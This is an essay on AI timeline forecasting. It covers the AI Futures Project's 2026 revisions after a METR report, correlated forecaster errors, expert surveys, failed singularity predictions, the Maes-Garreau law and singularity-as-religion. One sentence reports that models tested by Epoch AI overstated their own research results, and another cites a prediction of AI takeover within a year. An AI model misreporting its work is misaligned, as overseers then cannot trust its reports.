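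The team also graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51, so the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 new data had raised the figure to about 75%, and the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, counting each one separately instead of grouping them by category had already given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the team considered this a worse indicator.

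In the spring, AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), only three months after publishing a new model of AI progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) openly acknowledged the weaknesses of relying on METR's chart. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether each doubling should take less time than the last.

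That disagreement can put forecasters more than two years apart even when they use the same chart and the same starting point. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks and needs to reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. This requires 11 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, they take 77 months in total. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 48 months. At that shrinking pace, any number of doublings would fit within 70 months, as in Yudkowsky's old argument from chip speeds. The team's new preferred method was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies.

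### Five days in November

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the new forecast. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a score that METR combined from many tests, but after October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times as many. METR's 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was now responsible for roughly 80% of the extra speed, but called this figure very uncertain.

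The AI Futures Project published new dates five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The calculation is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9, which gives about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.08, a speed-up of only 8%, with the lowest of METR's alternative figures (1.1), and 2.5 with the highest.

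In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. When the team kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They found this date too early once they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Their final forecast was that such a researcher would arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

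Five simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. One extends the recent, faster pace of progress in a straight line. A second extends Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and a third uses those reports to estimate what each point on a test score is worth. A fourth extends a graph Anthropic published of how much of its own research it had automated. The fifth, a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assumes that better software alone can sustain runaway progress. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong together.

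Kokotajlo wrote on X on 11 November that he felt afraid, sad and angry, and Chinese readers could read about it a day later. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people were changing their timelines because of METR. The podcast host Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had argued with Felten about population growth, said on Patel's podcast that AIs might take over within six to twelve months.

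Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, moved in the same direction but not as far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are overreacting. He also asks why anyone needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The obvious answer is that the companies have an interest in sounding impressive, and METR had looked at the data. But outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence for its conclusion that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Anyone who changed their dates because of the report was partly trusting METR's judgement.

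Outside these circles the new dates persuaded few people. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. He believes the forecasters are sincere but finds their tone baffling. For instance, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had written a long and carefully worded post that put the chance of AI disrupting ordinary life within a year at perhaps 20%, with death among the possible reasons. The community sees such prose as a sign that the writer has thought hard, but to Wennerberg it looks as if the writer doesn't feel what he says. Wennerberg also reports the team's predicted year more accurately than its definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which he describes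 as able to match an employee of an AI company, much less than the team had predicted.

### Six ways to end up agreeing

**Deference.** Kokotajlo's 2021 story gave him a good record, which is a sensible reason to listen to him, but deference also changes how people describe their own views. In the LessWrong comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one user described his dates relative to those of two well-known forecasters, as closer to "Eli's" for superintelligence and closer to "Daniel's" for programming. After looking at his own numbers more carefully, he wrote that this "isn't that accurate".

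In what economists call an *information cascade*, people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have already said. Suppose people announce in turn whether AGI is near or far, and each has private evidence that is right two times out of three. If the first two both say "near", the third should say "near" too, even if her own evidence points to "far", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so the announcements from the third onward add no new information.

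In this example, the first two people have a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next pair starts over. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join it. If 101 people had instead written down their private evidence and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

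AI forecasters usually publish their reasons as well as their dates, which makes a pure cascade less likely. A reader who disagrees with METR's estimate of how difficult the questions are can redo the calculation and get a smaller speed-up. But a busy engineer who sees only that Kokotajlo, Christiano and Patel all became more worried in the same month is in much the same position as the third person in the example.

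People who use the same model can find the exact number on which they differ, but their forecasts all omit anything the model doesn't include. For example, someone replying to the user who had compared himself with Eli and Daniel asked for his "median parameters" in the authors' model.

Less formal comparisons circulate too. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate on LessWrong, includes an argument for early dates based on comparing OpenAI's language models to students. In that comparison, GPT-2 wrote at about middle-school level, GPT-3 at high-school level and GPT-4 like an undergraduate. Aschenbrenner used the same comparison, but with GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 in elementary school and GPT-4 as a clever high-school student. The two versions place GPT-2 years apart, so the scale can't be precise. Both liken the models to a growing child, which suggests that adulthood comes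 next.

**Vivid scenarios.** The more detail a story contains, the less likely it is that all of it will come true. If a plot has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole plot has about a 35% chance. Yet psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. AI 2027 benefits from this effect, intentionally or not. The detail also allowed Lifland and Kokotajlo to grade their work, and they say they worked hard to make predictions that could be proved wrong. A prediction that AI will change everything soon is too vague to grade this way.

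LessWrong can show the highest-scoring comments first, and it gives more weight to votes from users who have earned more points. Established members therefore have extra influence over what newcomers read. Users do reward criticism. The top comment in *robo's Shortform* (robo, 2024) accuses people worried about AI of a "Big Stupid" for researching AI when they could have been asking governments to ban the dangerous kind. It scored 120 points, while the next highest of the 56 comments scored 45. Its separate agreement score was 61, so most voters thought it was right. But robo is criticizing the community's strategy and takes the danger of an AI takeover for granted. The votes show that users tolerate harsh criticism of themselves, but they are little evidence of how users would treat someone who thought AGI was a century away.

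Status can also affect which forecasts people accept. Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, had "situational awareness", and readers who accept his argument can count themselves among them. Mowshowitz writes that anyone who does not give superintelligence in 2027 a meaningful chance is "making a clear mistake". He may be right, but an ambitious newcomer will also notice that dismissing the possibility makes a person look slow. Marx, by contrast, has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful, and anyone who took it seriously at Marx's talk risked being laughed at. Neither audience's reaction is evidence about when AGI will come.

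### What twenty forecasters are worth

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much agreement is worth when people share sources. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally good, and the typical squared size of each one's error is σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. At ρ = 0 one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and at ρ = 1 everyone makes the same mistake. The average of their forecasts then has an expected squared error of

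σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If the forecasters were independent, this would be σ²/n. The group is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters, namely

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With twenty forecasters and ρ = 0.7, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.7 = 14.3, and 20/14.3 is about 1.4.

| Correlation between errors | What 20 forecasters count for | What 1,000 forecasters count for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
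| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If each person is typically wrong by ten years, the average of twenty forecasts is wrong by about 2.2 years when their errors are independent, and by about 8.5 years when the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.7. Adding more people like them hardly reduces the error. A second group of twenty would reduce it more if its errors were unrelated to the first group's, even if they were just as correlated with each other. The two groups together would be equivalent to 2.8 independent forecasters, which is more than the first group could reach at any size.

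The 0.7 figure is illustrative, because nobody can calculate the real correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives and the errors are known. There are hints that it is well above zero. The forecasters who built the AI Futures model each set its parameters differently, yet even the most aggressive of them gave METR's result less than a one in 25 chance.

People outside the community also make mistakes together. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that score in July 2025. Anyone who had relied on that panel because its members were not AI enthusiasts would have replaced the enthusiasts' shared errors with the panel's.

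### Do surveys of experts solve the problem?

Surveys of AI researchers gather forecasts from beyond a few bloggers and their friends, but Fisher and Severini, who study how people argue about AI's future, think they can hide the forecasts' lack of independence rather than fix it. Their main example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used polls of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini argue that if the experts had absorbed their expectations from the singularity movement, the polls turned those expectations into apparently neutral data, which even readers who would have dismissed Kurzweil's charts could accept.

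They support this with details of a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. Only 31% of the people they approached replied, and about 68% of those who did came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who think AGI is a silly idea are unlikely to attend a conference about it or to answer questions about when it will arrive. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this kind of bias in their paper.

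The sample was clearly skewed, but that doesn't show where the respondents got their views. The survey also included a group of the most-cited AI researchers, who had no special connection with the conferences. Their median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, compared with 2040 among people from the AGI conferences. The choice of sample may have shifted the overall result by as much as ten years, but the group least likely to have picked up its views from singularitarians still gave a mid-century date. Only 29 of them replied, so this is weak evidence too. Fisher and Severini say only that the movement's influence on the results is "likely", and their evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

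Their point about what happens to expert opinion afterwards is easier to confirm. In May 2023 a large group of researchers and executives signed a short statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat. His description left out the many experts who disagreed.

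Newer surveys reach well beyond the organisers' own conferences. In the largest, by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that do every task better than people was still near the middle of the century. However, only about 15% of the researchers invited replied, a lower rate than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and a large sample doesn't correct for who chooses to reply. The thousands of answers are also not fully independent, because researchers at different universities read the same news about AI.

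Defenders of the forecasters can also point out that disagreement is public and often popular, and that a community that wanted only agreement would be unlikely to produce so much detailed criticism of the forecasts it favours. Mowshowitz told his readers that the most prominent forecasters had gone too far, and the AI Futures team explained at length how its own model had failed. Dan Williams, who writes about why people believe what they do, calls himself a "responsible" sceptic. He doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but he accepts that AI is improving quickly and that the enthusiasts are right about the direction. People in these communities argue less about whether AI is heading towards superhuman ability at all.

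People can also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Astronomers agree on the date of an eclipse because they all use the same laws and observations, and their agreement is no reason for suspicion. The formula counts shared errors, and people who rely on the same accurate evidence may share very little error. Williams lists several kinds of evidence for rapid progress, including thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities and computer-checked proofs of famous mathematical problems. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's forecast or on the reader's opinion of Kokotajlo.

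But the claim that AI has become very capable rests on much broader evidence than the claim that it will automate its own research in 2027. For the second claim, the November forecasts rely heavily on METR's measurements at one company. Williams also cites time horizons, which have been doubling every three to four months since 2024, but METR produces those too. To test the new dates, forecasters need a similar measurement at OpenAI or Google, preferably by people who did not work on the first one.

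## How have the predicted dates fared, and what do adherents do when a date moves?

It is too early to check the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. But since the 1950s people have been predicting when superhuman machines will arrive, and many of their dates have passed. The table lists each forecaster's predicted event and date.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
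|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | A machine designs a better one and science advances explosively | 1978, as a guess | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the century | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
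| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | Singularity | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Missed |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Roughly human-level AI | Even odds by 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's 1970 forecast comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original wording of many early predictions about AI. Yudkowsky gave the range of 2005 to 2020 in an email in January 2002. In his 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, even odds by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He still gave even odds for 2028 in 2023.

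Some of these misses are worse than others. Good only called his machine more probable than not, and a single outcome can't prove a forecast of even odds, like Legg's, wrong. You would need many such forecasts to see whether about half come true. Yudkowsky's range, which failed, was a much stronger claim.

Whether Vinge's prediction has failed depends on which of his dates you use. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, marks him wrong because he wrote in the abstract of his 1993 paper that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", which meant by 2023. In the body of the paper he allowed until 2030, so his main expectation is overdue, but his outer limit has not yet passed. Vinge, who died in 2024, wrote in *The Technological Singularity* (2010) that when friends asked him, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?", he told them he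 was keeping to the same dates.

Later accounts have also exaggerated some famous failed predictions. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon then listed jobs where people would keep the greatest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

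A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to what experts thought. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. The largest group, 42%, correctly expected them to take more than 50 years.

### Why Kurzweil scores anything from 7% to 94%

Kurzweil also published long lists of shorter-range predictions, especially for 2009 and 2019, so people can test his judgement before 2029. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 127 as correct, including 12 that were off by a year or two. Outsiders have judged his predictions to be much less accurate.

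Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked nine volunteers to rate 172 predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group on a volunteering website did the same. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated 105 of the statements about 2019. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, checked a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's admirers had cited as proof of his accuracy.

| Scorer | What they scored | Judged right or mostly right |
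|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | The same | 30% |
| The 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The scorers didn't agree on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. This appeared as two predictions on Armstrong's list. One volunteer marked the intelligent roads as a failure and the conventional roads as a success, and later wondered whether the success meant anything.

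Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower Kurzweil's score. If four statements depend on the same invention and it never arrives, a volunteer records four failures where Kurzweil might record one. The harshest method is to keep the statements together and count the prediction as correct only if every part is right. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 60% chance of coming true, the whole prediction has only a 22% chance.

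Vague wording makes the predictions harder to judge. One reader thought Kurzweil called a device "common" if you could buy it, whereas most people would expect to see it often. Kurzweil also knows what he meant, and naturally reads his own sentences in the way that best fits what happened.

None of these percentages measures skill, because the predictions weren't equally hard. Someone who predicted only that roads and taxes would still exist would score 100%. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for claims as specific as Kurzweil's, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. That seems fair. The volunteers' 30% to 42% is probably the best estimate for 2009, since several people other than Kurzweil did the scoring and allowed partial credit.

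A LessWrong commenter who looked at Kurzweil's 2019 predictions in 2020 noticed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. There was no sign of carbon nanotube computer chips, while neural networks were in wide use. Good speech recognition and translation apps had also arrived, but only in the previous few years. Timing is the weakest part of Kurzweil's record, yet Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026) still praised him for being right about *when* things would happen.

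### How the open dates look now

Computers can already pass an easy Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a harder version, with interviews lasting hours, by 2029. He has also made the far more demanding prediction that an AI will be able to do everything any human can do by then.

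AI can now do mathematics well beyond most people's ability. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala argued that managers can schedule progress that takes only *grind*, but nobody can schedule progress that depends on *insight*. They criticized forecasts based on chip speeds for treating AI as grind without showing that it needed no new insights. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that is central to the study of prime numbers and that AI helped to prove in November 2026.

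Two months earlier, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They showed that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, another famous problem that had been open for decades, the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month.

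These results weaken the old objection to Kurzweil and Moravec. Companies built the models largely by adding computing power and data, and the models then produced insights that people had failed to find. The objection was still fair in 2012, when nobody could have known this.

But Good's argument requires machines that can design machines well, and the evidence that such machines exist is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and the rest continued at its old speed, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger, but 26% is still far from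 a process that runs without people.

Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

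A likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians can state a problem exactly and check a proof by computer, so agents can try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures with little effort. A researcher looking for a better training method has to choose which ideas are worth an expensive experiment, then judge whether a small gain is real.

At the end of the twentieth century, Good's deadline, a computer could beat the world chess champion but could not hold an ordinary conversation. Legg's date of 2028 and Vinge's limit of 2030 are now both realistic. But people may still be arguing in 2031 about whether Vinge was right, because he never defined greater-than-human intelligence as carefully as Good did, and a machine can beat every mathematician at some problems without surpassing everyone at everything. Mathematical proofs are little help in judging Kurzweil's date of 2045,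 which depends on the total amount of machine intelligence.

### Do people pick dates they will live to see?

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays, worked out how old he would be on each date Yudkowsky had given for the singularity. As he remembered it, the date had moved from 2035, when he would be 83, to 2025 and then to 2008, when he would still be paying his mortgage. Yudkowsky advised him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the range of possible dates still extended to 2020.

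Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected that forecasters make this calculation too. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected people who had publicly predicted when they would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

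In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium in 2007, the writer Kevin Kelly turned Maes's observation into a law and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The *Maes-Garreau law* holds that most favourable predictions about future technology are due to come true just within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly also collected singularity forecasts, and in half of them the predicted date fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

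That is weak support, since the other half expected to miss it even if they lived to 100. Some of his data were also poor. He recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as 2005, the earliest year of a range, and Nick Bostrom's as 2004, though Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole century.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of those dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen within those five years on either side.

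AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tried another method on a later version of the data. If everyone expected AI at the end of an 80-year life, a 30-year-old would say it was 50 years away and a 70-year-old would say ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

The law therefore fails for human-level AI. AI Impacts notes that it could still hold for predictions of mind uploading, the kind Maes had studied, because uploading might save the forecaster's life and human-level AI might not. Nobody can check whether it does without her data.

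Armstrong and Sotala found better support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, since about a third of the predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. A cynic would say that this is close enough to make forecasters' work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which became one of the paper's best-known conclusions.

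Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they read it as recording whether an expert had made the prediction. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

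| Forecaster's field | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI research | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 50% |

The predicted dates still cluster, but mainly those from AGI researchers and futurists. Some of this clustering must come from selection, because people who think AGI is a century away rarely make it their career.

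The most prominent adherents no longer fit the joke, because the dates they predict are now close. If a forecaster says 2027 in November 2026, we will know whether they were right in little more than a year.

### How fast a date moves

There is a simple way to measure whether a forecast is receding. If someone names the year D₁ in year t₁, and later names D₂ in year t₂, the date has drifted by

(D₂ − D₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

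years per calendar year. Zero means that the date is fixed. At one, the event is always the same number of years away. A negative number means that the date is moving towards the present. Between zero and one, the date arrives late: an event 20 years away that slips by half a year every year will arrive in 40.

| Forecast | First date | Later date | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, explosive progress, then ultraintelligent machine | 1978 (in 1962) | 1994 (in 1970) | +2 |
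| Kurzweil, life expectancy rises by over a year every year | 2011 (in 2001) | 2029 (in 2016) | +1.2 |
| McCarthy, human-level AI | 5 to 500 years away (in 1977) | 5 to 500 years away (in 2002) | +1 |
| Vinge, latest date for greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 (in 1993) | 2030 (in 2010) | 0 |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 2029 (in 1999) | 2029 (in 2024) | 0 |
| AI researchers' median, every task done better | 2061 (in 2016) | 2047 (in 2023) | −2 |
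| Yudkowsky, singularity | 2021 (in 1996) | 2008 (in 2001) | −2.6 |
| LessWrong readers' median, singularity | 2080 (in 2011) | 2040 (in 2024) | −3.1 |

These rates are rough, particularly over short periods. LessWrong's median predicted date was 13 years later in the 2011 census than in the 2009 one, a drift of +6.5 years per year, probably because the 2011 census had more than six times as many respondents.

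An honest forecaster's date should often move later, because each year without the event rules out some of the earlier possibilities. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 thought the singularity was equally likely at any time from the start of 2005 to the end of 2030. The median date would be the start of 2018. If 2018 began with no singularity and no other news, the median would now be the middle of 2024, a drift of +0.5 years per year. McCarthy thought AI was waiting for new ideas that could come at any time. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, the expected wait never gets shorter, and the date should move one year later each year, a drift of exactly +1.

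A date that doesn't move therefore needs explaining too. Either encouraging evidence has arrived fast enough to offset the passing years, or the forecaster has stopped revising. Kurzweil seemed stubborn for keeping his 2029 date in 2010, but much less so after ChatGPT was released.

Kurzweil's forecast for longer life can't be excused in the same way. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year within ten years, which would let them keep putting off death. Luu puts the actual gains at the time at about 0.2 years per year in America and 0.3 worldwide, and says much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, which was 13 years away, compared with ten or less in his original forecast.

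People who move a predicted date closer justify the change with new information, which can be wrong. Yudkowsky gave Fehlinger several reasons for moving his predicted date to 2008. He had decided that a human-equivalent machine needed a thousand to ten thousand times less computing power than he had believed. He also wrote that he had worked out how to build one himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He now thought 2025 was "ridiculously far beyond" the likely date. LessWrong's readers had better evidence when they moved their dates closer, because they had seen what language models could do.

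### When Prophecy Fails

People who compare these communities to doomsday cults often cite a study from the 1950s. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told her followers that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue them beforehand. To study the group, the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined it with several hired observers, all pretending to be believers.

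*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that neither the saucer nor the flood arrived. Before dawn, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Members who had avoided publicity then began calling newspapers and looking for converts.

Festinger explained this with his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that contradict each other. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily admit that it was false. Persuading other people relieves the discomfort, because a belief that many people share seems more likely to be true. Festinger and his co-authors expected believers to seek converts only if they were deeply convinced, had done something that was hard to undo, and had support from one another. The prophecy also had to be specific enough to fail beyond doubt, and the believers had to recognise that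 it had failed.

Thomas Kelly (2025) challenges the whole account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. Using newly opened archives, he argues that the group had been seeking converts well before December, that Martin recanted, and that the group soon broke up. He also found that the researchers had interfered far more than they admitted. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later said he had set off the climactic events. According to Kelly, the researchers knew their main claims were false.

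Under another name, Martin did spend decades afterwards passing on messages from space beings, so she kept some of her beliefs. But the study can no longer support a general rule that failed prophecy strengthens belief. Laboratory experiments provide other evidence for cognitive dissonance.

### Doubling down, redefining or revising

Singularity forecasts rarely meet Festinger's conditions. Most give a range or a probability, so there is no single day when everyone can see that the forecast has failed. Yudkowsky's range ended in 2020, long after he had stopped defending it.

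The movement has also attracted more recruits when its predictions looked right than when they failed. Most of r/singularity's members joined after ChatGPT became famous, when the prediction suddenly looked more plausible. The Singularity Institute's seed AI had not appeared by 2010, but the institute did not respond to this failure with a recruiting drive, and by then its staff were mostly worried that somebody would succeed in building one.

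Kurzweil came closest to doubling down with his predictions about longer life. After the date failed, he moved it but kept the promise and the method. But nobody has shown that the failure made him more certain.

More often, adherents quietly redefine the prediction. When Kurzweil counts a prediction as right although it came true a year or two late, he changes the test after seeing the result. The definition of the singularity has also become easier to meet. The singularity that Altman announced in 2026, for example, was not the event Vinge had described. Redefining a prediction lets an adherent claim success early, while postponing it only avoids a failure, but both make the original forecast impossible to check.

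Critics also choose which dates to count. Boys Who Cried AI scores Vinge by the earlier of his two deadlines. It also lists 2010 as Yudkowsky's 2001 guess for a self-improving AI, although he had given a range up to 2020. The guess was wrong by either date, but the archive should have waited until 2020 to count it as a miss.

Adherents revise their dates openly more often than their reputation suggests, and they move them both later and earlier. Good moved his date in print from 1978 to about 1994. The owner of *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a long-running page of links, writes that in 1998 he expected the necessary technology between late 2010 and late 2014. He adds that people tend to push their singularity dates later as time passes. The AI Futures Project has published revisions in both directions, with its reasons. In 2002 a correspondent reminded Yudkowsky of his old prediction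 of 2006. Yudkowsky didn't remember it, but he took the man's word and gave his current range.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, written before July 2000, set 2010 as the target date for the singularity and added that 2005 would be better. He has since described such early forecasts as errors, and he has also stopped trying to build the machine that was meant to bring the singularity about.

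Adherents seem to revise their predictions openly most often where they write down exact forecasts and others can search the archive, as on the mailing lists and LessWrong. Hardly anybody asks public speakers or newsletter writers about what they predicted fifteen years ago. The record is also biased towards people who stayed. People who expected the singularity in 2010 and left when it didn't happen did not answer LessWrong's 2024 census, so nobody knows how many adherents lost interest after a missed date.

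## Is belief in the singularity a religion, and would that show it to be false?

Critics cite Dorothy Martin's followers to predict how adherents will behave when a predicted date passes without a singularity. Many also call belief in the singularity a religion, whether or not its predictions fail. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski criticised Bostrom's argument in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes him calling the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and a "nerd Apocalypse".

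Critics who call belief in the singularity a religion usually mean both that it resembles one and that nobody needs to take it seriously. Scholars have found strong resemblances, at least among some adherents, but these don't show that the forecast is false.

### Apocalyptic AI

The religion scholar Robert Geraci makes the best-known case that belief in the singularity resembles religion. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He calls the modern outlook *Apocalyptic AI*. The table follows the four-part summary of his theory in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019).

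| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| The divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body |
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| The world to come | A kingdom that God has purified of evil | A universe of intelligent computation |
| How people enter it | In glorified, angelic bodies | By copying their minds into machines |
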